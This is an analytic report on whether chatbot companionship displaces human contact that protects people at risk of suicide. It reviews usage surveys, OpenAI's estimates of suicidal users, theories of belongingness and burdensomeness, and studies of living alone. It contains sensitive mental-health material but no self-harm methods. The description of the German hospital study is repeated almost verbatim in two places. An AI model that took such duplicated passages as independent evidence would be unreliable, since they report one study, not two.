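# Whether AI Companionship Displaces Protective Human Contact for People at Risk of Suicide

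## The question, the people it concerns and the argument in four premises

AI companionship is the use of a chatbot for company, for emotional support or for confiding. Tens of millions of people now use chatbots this way, and some of them are thinking about suicide when they do. People who have close and frequent contact with others die by suicide less often than people who lack it. Hence the worry that talk with an AI may take the place of talk with people, and that for some users the lost talk was a protection. (A reader in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States, free and at any hour, and the online directory Find A Helpline lists services in other countries.)

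In an invented case, a woman in her thirties has had thoughts of suicide on and off for a year. She used to ring her sister most evenings. Since the spring she has talked to a chatbot before bed instead, and the sisters now speak only on Sundays. The question is whether her risk of suicide has gone up.

That depends on several things the story leaves out. The evening calls may have steadied her, or they may have ended in quarrels and left her feeling like a nuisance. The chatbot may have drawn her away from the phone, but her sister may instead have started working nights, or the woman may already have been withdrawing from everyone before she took up the chatbot. She may have told her sister about the suicidal thoughts, or they may only have discussed their mother. The chatbot may be a poor substitute for a sister who would have driven over, or it may be what finally got her to see a doctor.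 Answering the question means comparing her life now with the life she would have had without the chatbot, which researchers call the counterfactual and which nobody can observe.

Stated generally, the worry is an argument with four premises:

1. Contact with other people lowers the risk of suicide.
2. Using an AI companion reduces the contact that people have with one another.
3. The reduction reaches people at risk, and it reaches the contact that protects them.
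4. The AI does not make good the protection that they lose.

The conclusion is that AI companionship raises the suicide risk of some people by replacing human contact that protected them. It depends on all four premises. If people with many ties are healthier to begin with, and the ties themselves do nothing, then losing contact doesn't raise their risk. If chatbot users see their friends as often as before, they haven't lost any contact. If the loss falls only on happy people with many friends, or only on conversations that never protected anyone, it is a social change with no bearing on suicide. And if the AI provides as much protection as it removes, the person's risk stays the same.

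Evidence for the premises also has to concern the same people. If one study showed that chatbots cut into teenagers' time with friends, and another showed that regular visitors protect older men, the two together would still not establish the conclusion for either group. Moderate confidence in each premise does not justify much confidence in the whole argument. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41%.

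Chatbots could be dangerous even if the argument fails. A chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal message might harm someone who has kept all their human contacts, and preventing that kind of harm calls for different remedies.

### Terms

In this report, an AI companion is any chatbot that someone uses for company, emotional support or confiding. This includes Replika, which its maker sells as a companion, and ChatGPT when a user confides in it about a divorce. Defining the term by use matters because the best-known figures on suicidal users come from ChatGPT, a general assistant.

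A person at risk is someone with current or recent suicidal thoughts, a past attempt, or severe distress together with few close ties. Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life. A suicide attempt is a nonfatal act of self-harm done with at least some intention of dying. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and most who attempt it do not go on to die by suicide. A rise or fall in ideation matters, but it does not show that deaths have risen or fallen.

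Protective contact is human contact that lowers suicide risk in any way. Displacement is a fall in human contact caused by a technology. A technology that leaves human contact intact or increases it is a complement.

Loneliness, isolation and living alone are also distinct. Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Isolation means having few contacts, and living alone means being the only person in a household. A widower who lives alone may see his daughters every day and not feel lonely, while a student in a crowded flat may be desperately lonely. The difference between loneliness and isolation matters most here, because a chatbot could plausibly ease a person's loneliness while the number of people who would notice something wrong keeps shrinking. In a study that measured only loneliness, this would appear as an improvement.

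### How many people, and which

Surveys of AI companionship disagree widely, mostly because they ask about different things. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 10% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 reported ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) put the share for emotional support at one in five among adults under 30. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) used a broader category and found that 27% of American adult internet users have significant social or emotional interactions with AI, including confiding, role-play and advice on important life issues. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the AI a friend.

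Use is more common among the young. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and released the results in November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if everyone in the remaining 7% used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users, so at least about four fifths of companion users had a close friend they met face to face. The popular picture of the friendless user therefore fits only a minority of them, though having one good friend does not take anyone out of danger.

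People who used AI as a friend did report more loneliness, but the Gallup researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI changes their social lives, or whether something else causes both. They also wrote that their data could not establish whether AI companionship "supplements or substitutes for human relationships".

Younger children use chatbots too. A survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's media, found that nearly two in three teens and tweens do, many of them when stressed, lonely or anxious, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in October 2026 that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes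 a day* (2026). Fifteen minutes is a small part of the day, but it is about the length of a phone call home, so the low average does not settle whether ChatGPT replaced a conversation that mattered. The average also reveals little about the heaviest users.

*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found in June 2026 that 39% of US adults thought chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought they do more to help. Adults under 30, the group that most often gets emotional support from chatbots, were the most pessimistic, with 49% saying chatbots do more to hurt and 23% saying they do more to help. These opinions can't establish whether the premises are true, but they suggest that the worry is not just older people's suspicion of a new habit.

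The main figure for people at risk comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) pairs that share with an estimated 800 million weekly users, which works out at 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI does not appear to have updated the estimate. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) still relied on the 2025 release for its figure of more than a million.

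The estimate is rough, and OpenAI presented it as an initial analysis that might change materially. One difficulty is that when a condition is very rare, even a good detector flags many people who do not have it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.10% of users truly show suicidal planning or intent in a week, and that the detector catches four in five of them but wrongly flags 7 in every 10,000 other users. It would then flag 0.15% of users (0.08% plus 0.07%), and nearly half of those flags would be false alarms.

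The 0.15% figure also undercounts people at risk, because it includes only users who show explicit signs of planning or intent. It leaves out users who only hint and users who have suicidal thoughts without a plan. Ajmani and colleagues cite a figure of 12.8 million American adults, about one in twenty, who seriously considered suicide in 2023. That figure covers a year in one country and the 0.15% covers a week worldwide, so they are not directly comparable, but people at risk in the sense defined above are surely a much larger group than the 0.15%.

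In the same release, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This estimate bears more closely on displacement because the company's concerns included exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships. The two groups overlap to some extent, but OpenAI did not publish how much. That overlap is the first place to look for the people the four premises describe. Neither estimate shows what these users would otherwise have done or whether they had told anyone else.

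Ajmani and colleagues give some idea of what such users might say about that. They collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, meaning an emotional state that overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping, and interviewed 16 mental health experts. Respondents often went to the AI because they could not reach a professional or feared burdening other people. The interpersonal theory of suicide holds that believing oneself a burden contributes to the wish to die. Without the chatbot, someone in that position might have told nobody, in which case it displaced no human contact. Or they might have called someone despite dreading it, in which case the chatbot displaced that call.

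The sample cannot show which is more common. The researchers recruited through Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and admitted only people who had already used AI in a crisis, so the study excluded anyone who called a friend and never used a chatbot. The experts considered human connection an essential step in managing a crisis and thought a chatbot should lead people towards it.

### Reading the statistics

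Most of the evidence on the four premises comes as one of a few kinds of number.

A standardised coefficient, usually written β, is the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in a predictor when the other variables in the model stay fixed. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. If β is −0.20 for contact and suicidal ideation, people one standard deviation above average in contact score a fifth of a standard deviation lower on ideation. With a single predictor, β equals the correlation, and its square is the share of variation that the two measures have in common, here 4%. Coefficients of this size are common in research on social life, and they can matter across a population while predicting very little about one person.

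An odds ratio compares odds, where the odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). For rare events, it is close to the ratio of probabilities. An odds ratio of 2 raises a 1% chance to 1.98%, for example. For common events, the two can differ widely. The same odds ratio raises a 40% chance to 57%, not the 80% that "twice as likely" would suggest. The difference is large in some of the groups researchers study, such as patients in psychiatric care, because suicidal ideation is fairly common among them.

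A hazard ratio, used in studies that follow people over time, compares the rates at which an event occurs in two groups, counting at each moment only the people to whom it has not yet happened. A hazard ratio of 0.5 for people with close ties means that they die by suicide at half the rate of the comparison group. The ratio does not include the starting rate, so the same ratio can correspond to very different numbers of deaths prevented. Halving a rate of 20 deaths per 100,000 people a year prevents 10 of them, and halving a rate of 500 prevents 250.

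Mediation analysis asks how much of an effect travels through some intermediate step, and it fits the present argument unusually well. Let *a* be the effect of chatbot use on human contact, *b* the effect of contact on ideation, and *c′* whatever chatbot use does to ideation by other routes. In a simple linear model,

total effect = *c′* + *a* × *b*.

The premise that contact protects means that *b* is negative, and the premise that chatbots reduce contact means that *a* is negative. If *a* is −0.2 and *b* is −0.3, their product is +0.06, a small rise in ideation through lost contact. Whether the AI offsets this rise depends on *c′*. If *c′* is −0.06, the two effects cancel. If it is −0.10, ideation falls slightly overall, even though chatbots still reduce contact.

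The formula cannot show whether the loss reaches people at risk, because *a* and *b* are averages. If 5% of users are at risk and their contact falls by 0.4 while everyone else's stays the same, the average fall is 0.02, too small for most studies to detect. In a mediation analysis, *b* can be interpreted as a causal effect only if no unmeasured factor affects both contact and ideation. Depression affects both, since it makes people withdraw and think about suicide. When researchers measure everything in a single survey, they also cannot be sure whether the change in contact or the ideation came first.

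A randomised trial deals with part of this problem by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not. Depressed people and people with attentive relatives then end up in both groups in about equal numbers, so a later difference too large to be explained by luck can be attributed to the chatbot. In a variant called a deactivation experiment, existing users give up a technology for a time. Such trials can test whether AI use reduces contact, but they are nearly useless for measuring deaths. At a rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a trial that followed 1,000 people for a year would see an average of 0.1 deaths, so investigators measure loneliness, time with other people or, less often, suicidal ideation. Many trials also exclude anyone in acute danger, for good ethical reasons, so the strongest kind of evidence leaves out many of the people the question is about.

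Forkmann, Glaesmer and colleagues (2020), in *Interpersonal theory of suicide*, recruited 308 patients who had come to 13 German hospitals because of severe suicidal ideation or a recent attempt. The patients filled in questionnaires on belongingness, burdensomeness and capability, and the researchers contacted them again after 3, 9 and 12 months. Of the 175 patients with complete information on attempts, 43 had made at least one during the year.

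The three-way combination of thwarted belongingness, burdensomeness and capability did not predict which patients would attempt suicide. Burdensomeness predicted attempts, with an odds ratio of 2.34 per standard deviation (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 3.58). In a group where about a quarter attempt suicide, a burdensomeness score one standard deviation higher would correspond to a rise in a patient's chance of an attempt from 25% to roughly 43%. A randomly chosen patient who attempted suicide would have a higher burdensomeness score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Patients who went on to attempt suicide had also scored higher on thwarted belongingness at the start, but it no longer predicted attempts in the model that included burdensomeness and capability.

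The German study lacked complete information on 43% of its patients, although these patients did not differ from the rest on anything measured at the start. It counted suicide attempts of every kind, whereas the theory concerns lethal and nearly lethal ones. It also used one questionnaire to predict attempts over a whole year, though belongingness and burdensomeness can both swing widely within hours. Finally, everyone in the sample was already seriously suicidal, which limits how well a variable that explains who comes to want to die can predict who makes an attempt. That could reasonably explain why belongingness did not predict attempts, but burdensomeness did predict them in the same sample.

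## Belongingness and its part in suicide risk

Contact with other people might lower the risk of suicide because people need it and suffer without it. In *The Need to Belong*, Baumeister and Leary (1995) gave this old idea the form that psychologists now use. They proposed that people have a basic drive to form and keep strong, stable relationships. To satisfy it, they argued, a person needs frequent contact with the same people that is pleasant, or at least not unpleasant, within a lasting bond in which they care about each other.

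A person can meet one condition without the other. A hotel receptionist may chat happily with forty guests a day and have nobody who would ask about her medical scan. A father who works overseas may be sure of his children's love but speak to them only once a month. In the invented case of the two sisters, moving from nightly to Sunday calls makes contact less frequent without changing the bond, so on this account the woman has lost something even if her sister loves her as much as ever.

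Baumeister and Leary gathered evidence that people form attachments readily, resist breaking them, and tend to fare worse in health and well-being without them. They also considered satiation and substitution. If the need to belong works like hunger, people with enough close ties should be less eager for new ones, and a new tie should be able to make up for a lost one. Substitution matters here because displacing human contact does no harm if something adequate replaces it, though whether an AI could is a separate question. This does not yet address suicide, since an unmet need might make people miserable without making them want to die.

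### The interpersonal theory of suicide

*First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour* (Yöyen and Keleş, 2024) describes an early theory by the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who argued in 1897 that suicide becomes more common as people's ties to society weaken. Durkheim also thought that very tight social integration could lead to suicide. His theory concerned the suicide rates of whole societies, and it does little to explain why one isolated person comes to want to die and another does not.

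The psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed a theory of suicide in 2005. Van Orden, Witte and colleagues, including Joiner, restated it precisely enough to test in *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (2010). Because most people who think about suicide never attempt it, they inferred that the wish to die and the ability to act on it have different causes.

In Van Orden and colleagues' theory, two states produce the desire for suicide. The first, thwarted belongingness, is an unmet need to belong. Its two parts, loneliness and the absence of relationships in which care runs both ways, roughly match Baumeister and Leary's two conditions for meeting that need. Someone who receives plenty of help but feels she supports no one still lacks part of what the theory requires for belonging. The second state, perceived burdensomeness, combines self-hatred with the belief that one is a liability to others.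 Van Orden and colleagues hold that this belief is mistaken in the vast majority of cases, if not all, and that therapy can change it.

According to the theory, either state in its complete form is enough to cause passive suicidal ideation, which means wishing to be dead. Active desire, meaning thoughts of taking one's own life, arises when both states are present and the person believes neither will ever change. Even then, most people do not act. Acting also requires what the theory calls acquired capability, a reduced fear of death and a higher tolerance for pain that develop through painful or frightening experiences such as combat or childhood abuse. A person can have this capability without wishing to die.

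Researchers can check several predictions that follow. Thwarted belongingness and perceived burdensomeness should each go with suicidal ideation. Ideation should be worst where both are high, and serious attempts should be most likely where capability is high as well. The prediction about ideation describes an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. Let *T* stand for thwarted belongingness and *B* for perceived burdensomeness, both in standard deviations from the average. Then

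ideation = *b₀* + *b₁T* + *b₂B* + *b₃TB*,

and a rise of one standard deviation in *T* raises ideation by *b₁* + *b₃B*. Suppose, with invented values, that *b₁* is 0.15 and *b₃* is 0.10. For a person one standard deviation below average in burdensomeness, the rise is 0.05. For a person two standard deviations above average it is 0.35, seven times as large.

If the theory is right, the same loss of contact is much more dangerous for someone who already feels like a burden. Van Orden and colleagues add that active suicidal desire develops only when a person both lacks belonging and feels like a burden, so the absence of either state is likely to save lives. This complicates the displacement argument. If the nightly calls left the woman in the invented case feeling like a nuisance, giving them up would weaken her belonging but might also make her feel like less of a burden, and it is unclear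 from the theory which change would matter more. Respondents in the crisis study by Ajmani and colleagues, who often turned to a chatbot for fear of burdening people, may have been giving up some belonging to avoid feeling like a burden.

### How the predictions have fared

Early results were encouraging. Van Orden and colleagues describe a study of undergraduates in which even students at the 90th percentile of thwarted belongingness showed no raised suicidal ideation unless they also felt burdensome. The two states correlated at 0.58, so they shared about a third of their variance. In *Main Predictions of the Interpersonal-Psychological Theory of Suicidal Behavior*, Joiner, Van Orden and colleagues (2009) then studied suicidal young adults in clinical care. The combination of low belonging, burdensomeness and number of past attempts helped distinguish those whose current crisis included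 an attempt from those who had only thought about suicide, beyond what depression could explain. However, the researchers used past attempts as a stand-in for capability, and past attempts predict further attempts under almost any theory.

In *The emperor's new clothes*, Hjelmeland and Knizek (2019) criticize the interpersonal theory of suicide but describe it as by far the most popular theory in the field. Chu, Buchman-Schmitt and colleagues (2017), in *The interpersonal theory of suicide*, pooled a decade of research on it, starting from 375 potentially relevant reports in English. As the theory predicts, thwarted belongingness and burdensomeness together were associated with suicidal ideation, and the two combined with capability were associated with a larger number of past suicide attempts. But the effects of these combinations were modest, and other combinations of the same variables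 predicted suicide risk about as well. This second finding means the data support the theory's components but give little support to the particular way it combines them.

Most of those researchers asked people about their feelings and their past attempts at the same time. Following people over time is a stricter test. For *Interpersonal theory of suicide*, Forkmann, Glaesmer and colleagues (2020) recruited 308 patients in 13 German hospitals who had come in because of severe suicidal ideation or a recent attempt. The patients filled in questionnaires on belongingness, burdensomeness and capability, and the researchers contacted them again after 3, 9 and 12 months. They obtained complete information on attempts from 175 patients, 43 of whom had attempted suicide at least once during the year.

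The three-way combination of thwarted belongingness, burdensomeness and capability did not predict which patients attempted suicide. Burdensomeness did, with an odds ratio of 2.34 per standard deviation (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 3.58). In a group where about a quarter attempt suicide, a burdensomeness score one standard deviation higher would correspond to a chance of roughly 43% instead of 25%. A randomly chosen patient who attempted suicide would have a higher burdensomeness score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Patients who went on to attempt suicide had also scored higher on thwarted belongingness at the start, but thwarted belongingness did not predict attempts in the model that included burdensomeness and capability.

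The German result has weak points. The researchers lacked complete information on 43% of the patients, although these patients did not differ from the rest on any variable studied. The theory concerns lethal and nearly lethal attempts, but the study counted attempts of every kind. It also used one questionnaire to predict attempts over a whole year, although both states fluctuate a good deal over much shorter periods. And since everyone in the sample had recently been seriously suicidal, a variable that explains who comes to want to die could explain little of the difference between them. This could reasonably explain why belongingness did not predict attempts, but the same limitation applied to burdensomeness, which did predict them.

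None of these studies tests whether being with people changes how much someone feels they belong, a link the displacement argument needs. Hallensleben, Glaesmer and colleagues (2020), in *How Is the Presence of Company Related to Thwarted Belongingness*, looked for that link in real time. They lent smartphones to patients with depression in three German hospitals, all of whom had current or past suicidal thoughts, and analysed the answers of 73. Up to ten times a day for six days, the phones prompted patients to rate how lonely they felt and how strongly they felt that they did not belong, which gave a combined score from 0 to 8. Patients also recorded whether anyone was with them and whether they would have preferred otherwise. They answered 3,953 prompts, about 90% of the total.

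Patients felt less thwarted belongingness in company than alone, and the more they wanted the company, the less thwarted they felt. Patients with a partner also had lower thwarted belongingness scores. Scores changed over the six days, with 43% of the variation occurring within individual patients and the rest between patients. Part of the analysis compared each patient's scores at different moments, so a lasting trait such as shyness can't explain that part of the result. The researchers also adjusted for passing low mood. They could not rule out reverse causation, in which patients retreat to their rooms because they feel for an hour that they belong nowhere.

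The study gives the first premise only limited support. When patients were alone, they had no wish for company about 42% of the time, and when they were in company, they strongly wished to be alone 9% of the time. Replacing unwanted company may therefore not reduce a person's sense of belonging. The link between company and belonging was also weaker in the more depressed patients, so those in the worst state may get the least relief from having someone there. The hospital ward was an unusual setting, because patients had company at 63% of the prompts, often without having to arrange it, whereas a person who feels low at home has to contact someone.

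### Why belongingness predicts less well than burdensomeness

The gap that the German patients showed appears throughout this literature. Hallensleben and colleagues report that in *A systematic review of the predictions of the Interpersonal-Psychological Theory* (Ma, Batterham and colleagues, 2016), 83% of the tests of the link between burdensomeness and suicidal ideation were statistically significant, compared with 40% of those for thwarted belongingness. Counting significant tests is a crude method, because a small study can easily miss a real effect, and Ma and colleagues noted that many of the studies relied on students and on a single survey. Still, 40% is well above the 5% expected by chance, so the association between thwarted belongingness and suicidal ideation is probably real but fairly weak.

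Ma and colleagues wrote a new and better questionnaire for thwarted belongingness, but belongingness was still more weakly related to suicidal thoughts than burdensomeness was. In another smartphone study that Hallensleben and colleagues cite, burdensomeness predicted ideation a few hours later and belongingness did not. In one study of 491 psychiatric inpatients, however, thwarted belongingness on admission predicted ideation at discharge, even after researchers controlled for how suicidal the patients were at admission.

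A different objection concerns people who have plenty of contact but are still at risk. Cheung, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping interpersonal-to-cognitive pathways with suicidal ideation*, argue that a theory about missing connections explains too little of the risk in marriages and in the military, where connections exist but work badly. Hostile, critical or dismissive relationships do not meet the need to belong and are themselves painful. Hjelmeland and Knizek object more generally that suicide depends heavily on context, and they are surprised that so many researchers have embraced a theory made up of three internal factors.

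Van Orden and colleagues answered the point about hostile ties in 2010. On their definition, merely having connections does not satisfy the need to belong, so a marriage full of contempt counts as thwarted belongingness. They also hold that belonging and burdensomeness can exist together in one relationship. They imagine a prisoner whose wife and children visit every month. He enjoys the visits and feels cared for, but believes that the strain on his family is too great and that they would be better off without him. This answer works as a defence of the theory, but it narrows what the first premise can claim. If only some contact satisfies the need, a study that counts hours with family mixes protective hours with harmful ones, and a fall in the total could reflect a loss of either.

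The theory's defenders can also argue that the usual statistical test, which holds burdensomeness fixed, understates the effect of thwarted belongingness. People who feel that they do not belong may come to see themselves as a burden. Cheung and colleagues surveyed 205 people at universities in Hong Kong and found that a model running in sequence from thwarted belongingness through burdensomeness and hopelessness to suicidal ideation fitted the answers better than one in which they all had a common cause. If the sequence is right, holding burdensomeness fixed removes the route by which thwarted belongingness affects ideation. Suppose that thwarted belongingness acts only through burdensomeness, that a one-point rise in it raises burdensomeness by 0.5, and that each point of burdensomeness raises ideation by 0.4. The one-point rise then raises ideation by 0.2, but an analysis that compares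 only people with equal burdensomeness would put the effect at zero.

That would explain the German hospital result rather well. But a single survey cannot establish which feeling came first, and people who think they are a burden may well withdraw and end up lonely. Suggestive evidence also comes from Hong Kong, where the link between not belonging and feeling like a burden was stronger in people who dealt with being hurt by avoiding others.

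Another defence of the theory is less attractive. Van Orden and colleagues say that a completely unmet need to belong causes passive suicidal ideation, and that prolonged deprivation is more dangerous. Few participants in a typical study will be that deprived, so a weak result does not refute the theory. But if only the rarest cases can refute it, the theory gives little guidance about a student who sees her friends twice a week instead of four times.

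### Connectedness as a brake: the three-step theory

*The Three-Step Theory (3ST)*, published by the psychologists Klonsky and May in 2015, gives connection a different role. In the first step, pain (usually psychological) combines with hopelessness to produce suicidal ideation. In the second, connectedness keeps ideation from escalating in people who have both, unless their pain outweighs their connectedness. In the third, people with strong ideation attempt suicide if they have the capacity. On this account, a lack of connection need not start suicidal thinking, though it may be one of many sources of pain.

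The two theories differ on how displacement could raise suicide risk. In the interpersonal theory, losing touch with people can itself create a wish to die. In the three-step theory, the loss matters most to someone who is already in pain and without hope, and whose connection to others has kept suicidal thoughts in check. Such a person could get worse without any increase in pain, because they have lost some of that connection.

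Klonsky and May first examined the theory with questionnaires from 910 American adults, and other researchers have since tested its second step. Dhingra, Klonsky and Tapola, in *An empirical test of the three-step theory of suicide*, found among 665 British university students that connectedness was protective in those high on both pain and hopelessness. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *A test of the three-step theory of suicide among Chinese people*, studied 1,097 college students, about 21% of whom reported suicidal ideation, and also found connectedness most protective in those high on both. *Examining the Three-Step Theory (3ST) of suicide in a prospective study* covered 190 psychiatric inpatients, 102 of whom the researchers assessed again three months after discharge. The results broadly supported the theory, and pain and hopelessness predicted suicidal desire weeks and months later.

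These findings support a role for connection more consistently than those for the interpersonal theory do, but the comparison makes the newer theory look slightly stronger than it is. Klonsky and May define connectedness broadly enough to include attachment to a job, a project or a sense of purpose as well as to people. A student who scores high on it may be close to her family or absorbed in her degree, but a chatbot could displace only the first kind of connection by taking up evenings she would have spent with them. The student surveys also measured everything at once, so low connectedness in suicidal students may be partly a result of their suicidal thoughts.

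### What felt belonging contributes to the first premise

Loneliness is associated with suicide planning and attempts as well as suicidal ideation. In *Loneliness as an Interface Between Alzheimer's Disease and Suicidal Behaviour*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of loneliness and found odds ratios of 2.17 for ideation, 2.36 for planning and 2.54 for attempts. In a group where 5% of people think about suicide, an odds ratio of 2.17 would put the share among lonely people at about 10%. Their odds ratio for death by suicide, 4.9, comes from a single case–control study and deserves less weight. They also found that depression was the factor studies most often linked to loneliness, and they describe the two as worsening each other, so these ratios overstate the effect of loneliness alone.

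Laboratory experiments give stronger evidence of cause and effect, but they study outcomes further removed from suicide. Van Orden and colleagues review a series of experiments in which researchers told randomly chosen participants that they were likely to end up alone later in life. Hearing this impaired their self-control and led them to take self-defeating risks. It also made them more eager to connect with others, which suggests that people who feel shut out often repair the loss themselves. But they were not more eager to connect with people who had rejected them or people they would not meet in person. Someone who sees everyone around her as rejecting may therefore be least able to replace lost contact.

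The first premise holds in a limited form for felt belonging. People who feel that they do not belong think about suicide more often, and wanted company is associated with a stronger sense of belonging, at least while it lasts. The effect on suicidal thoughts is probably small for most people and larger for those who already feel like a burden, or who are in pain and see no way out. There is less evidence on suicide attempts and almost none on deaths. None of these research teams has followed the same people as they lost contact, then lost their sense of belonging, then had suicidal thoughts, which is the path displacement would have to take. Other people can also protect someone without making them feel less alone, as when a flatmate comes home early and interrupts a crisis, which is one reason to look separately at living alone and suicide.

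## The protection that other people give by being there

A flatmate who comes home because her shift has ended may interrupt a suicidal crisis without ever knowing it. People who are around for their own reasons protect one another in this unplanned way, forming what can be called an incidental safety net.

People nearby can protect someone at risk of suicide in four ways. They may notice a change, as when a colleague sees that a man has stopped coming to lunch. They may hear about suicidal thoughts, which people sometimes mention to whoever happens to be there. They may interrupt an attempt, on purpose or by happening to walk in. And they may ring a doctor or call an ambulance.

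Belonging is a feeling, but the safety net depends on who is within reach. A lodger may feel alone in a house where the landlady would knock if he hadn't come down by noon. A woman devoted to a sister abroad may feel that she belongs and still have nobody who would hear her at night. In the invented case of the two sisters, the evening calls let one sister notice a change in the other or be told of one, but she could hardly have interrupted an attempt from another town. A questionnaire about thwarted belongingness would not capture most of these differences.

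### Living alone and suicide

Researchers rarely record whether someone might have walked in on a person at risk, but they often record who lives alone. *Living alone, loneliness and lack of emotional support as predictors of suicide* (Shaw, Cullen and colleagues, 2021) used data from UK Biobank, a British health study that recruited about half a million volunteers, mostly aged 40 to 70, between 2006 and 2010. Participants reported who lived with them, whether they often felt lonely, and how often they could confide in someone close. The researchers searched death records up to 2017 or 2018 and found 266 suicides, 181 of them among men. They also searched English hospital records up to 2015 and found 1,060 people admitted for self-harm, whatever their intent.

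Men who lived alone died by suicide at 3.57 times the rate of men who lived with a partner, or roughly 20 deaths per 100,000 a year against 6, calculated from the published figures. Part of the gap reflects other differences between the two groups. The ratio fell to 2.72 when the researchers adjusted for age, employment, education, deprivation and similar characteristics, and to 2.35 when they added physical and mental health, drinking and smoking. Also adjusting for loneliness and whether the men had someone to confide in lowered it only to 2.02, which suggests that these are not the main reasons men living alone are at higher risk.

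The result for hospital admissions was quite different, as these fully adjusted hazard ratios from Shaw and colleagues show. The comparison groups are people living with a partner and people who did not often feel lonely, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| | Living alone | Often lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Men, suicide death | 2.02 (1.40–2.93) | 1.39 (0.97–1.99) |
| Men, hospital admission for self-harm | 1.06 (0.83–1.34) | 1.74 (1.40–2.16) |
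| Women, suicide death | 1.25 (0.72–2.15) | 0.92 (0.54–1.57) |
| Women, hospital admission for self-harm | 1.04 (0.85–1.28) | 1.89 (1.57–2.28) |

One reading is that feeling close to someone makes a man less likely to harm himself, and having someone in the house makes a crisis less likely to end in death. On that reading, a chatbot that eased a man's loneliness would not reduce the danger of having no one else in the house.

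The table supports only part of this. Among men, the intervals for living alone do not overlap between deaths and admissions, so that difference is probably real. The intervals for loneliness overlap heavily, so loneliness may matter about as much for deaths as for admissions. The ratio of 1.39 for loneliness and deaths is far below the 4.9 that Rodrigues and colleagues reported, partly because Shaw and colleagues adjusted for many other factors.

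Two results for men are harder to explain if another person's mere presence protects against suicide. Men who shared a home with someone other than a partner lived with parents, grown-up children, friends or lodgers, any of whom could walk in, yet they died by suicide at 1.72 times the rate of men with partners (interval 1.03 to 2.88). Lonely men also seemed to get no protection from a partner. Compared with men who lived with a partner and were not lonely, every other group of men had about three times the risk, including lonely men who lived with a partner.

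Shaw and colleagues suggest that burdensomeness may be involved. A man who is lonely despite living with his wife may be in a failing relationship, and a man without a partner may feel that he has fallen short of what men are supposed to be. Another possibility is that a partner protects only when paying attention. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, because the 181 deaths are spread over six combinations of household and loneliness.

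Some of the difference between deaths and admissions could also come from how cases are recorded. A man who harms himself appears in hospital data only if he reaches a hospital, which is more likely if someone else is at home. A man who lives alone may survive and never be counted, or may die because nobody was there to get help. Both outcomes would link living alone to deaths but not to admissions, even if men who live alone harm themselves no more often than other men. Under this explanation, people at home would still be protective, because they bring help.

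Unmeasured differences between the men are a more serious worry. UK Biobank had no data on personality disorder, conflict or stressful events, and its measures of depression were crude. Men who avoid doctors would have looked healthier in the data than they were. A divorce can leave a man both living alone and in despair, and a single survey cannot separate the two. The volunteers were also unusual, since only 5.5% of the people invited took part and their suicide rate was below the national rate.

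Shaw and colleagues found no clear link between living alone and suicide death among women. But the estimate is based on only 85 deaths, and its confidence interval runs from a risk about a quarter lower to one more than twice as high.

Narita, Shinozaki and colleagues (2024), in *Time-varying living arrangements and suicide death in the general population sample*, improved on a single survey by asking Japanese adults about their households twice, five years apart. They followed 86,749 people for up to 14 years, during which 306 died by suicide. People who lived alone both times had 4.00 times the risk of those who lived with someone both times (interval 1.83 to 7.41). Over the whole period, the risk was roughly 1.5% for the first group and 0.4% for the second, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. The 3,507 people whose household changed between the two surveys had a smaller increase in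 risk, which could be due to chance.

Narita and colleagues suggest that living alone may reduce a person's sense of belonging and give other people fewer chances to intervene, though they did not test either mechanism. They calculated that an unmeasured factor would need a risk ratio of about 7.5 with both living alone and suicide to fully explain the association between them. A risk ratio of about 3 would be enough for the confidence interval to include no effect, and severe mental illness could plausibly be linked that strongly to both. The researchers had no data on diagnoses and used reported stress and enjoyment of life as proxies. People who persistently lived alone also had a 56% higher risk of dying from other causes. Some of that increase may come from having nobody to call an ambulance, but some probably reflects poorer health or fewer resources to begin with.

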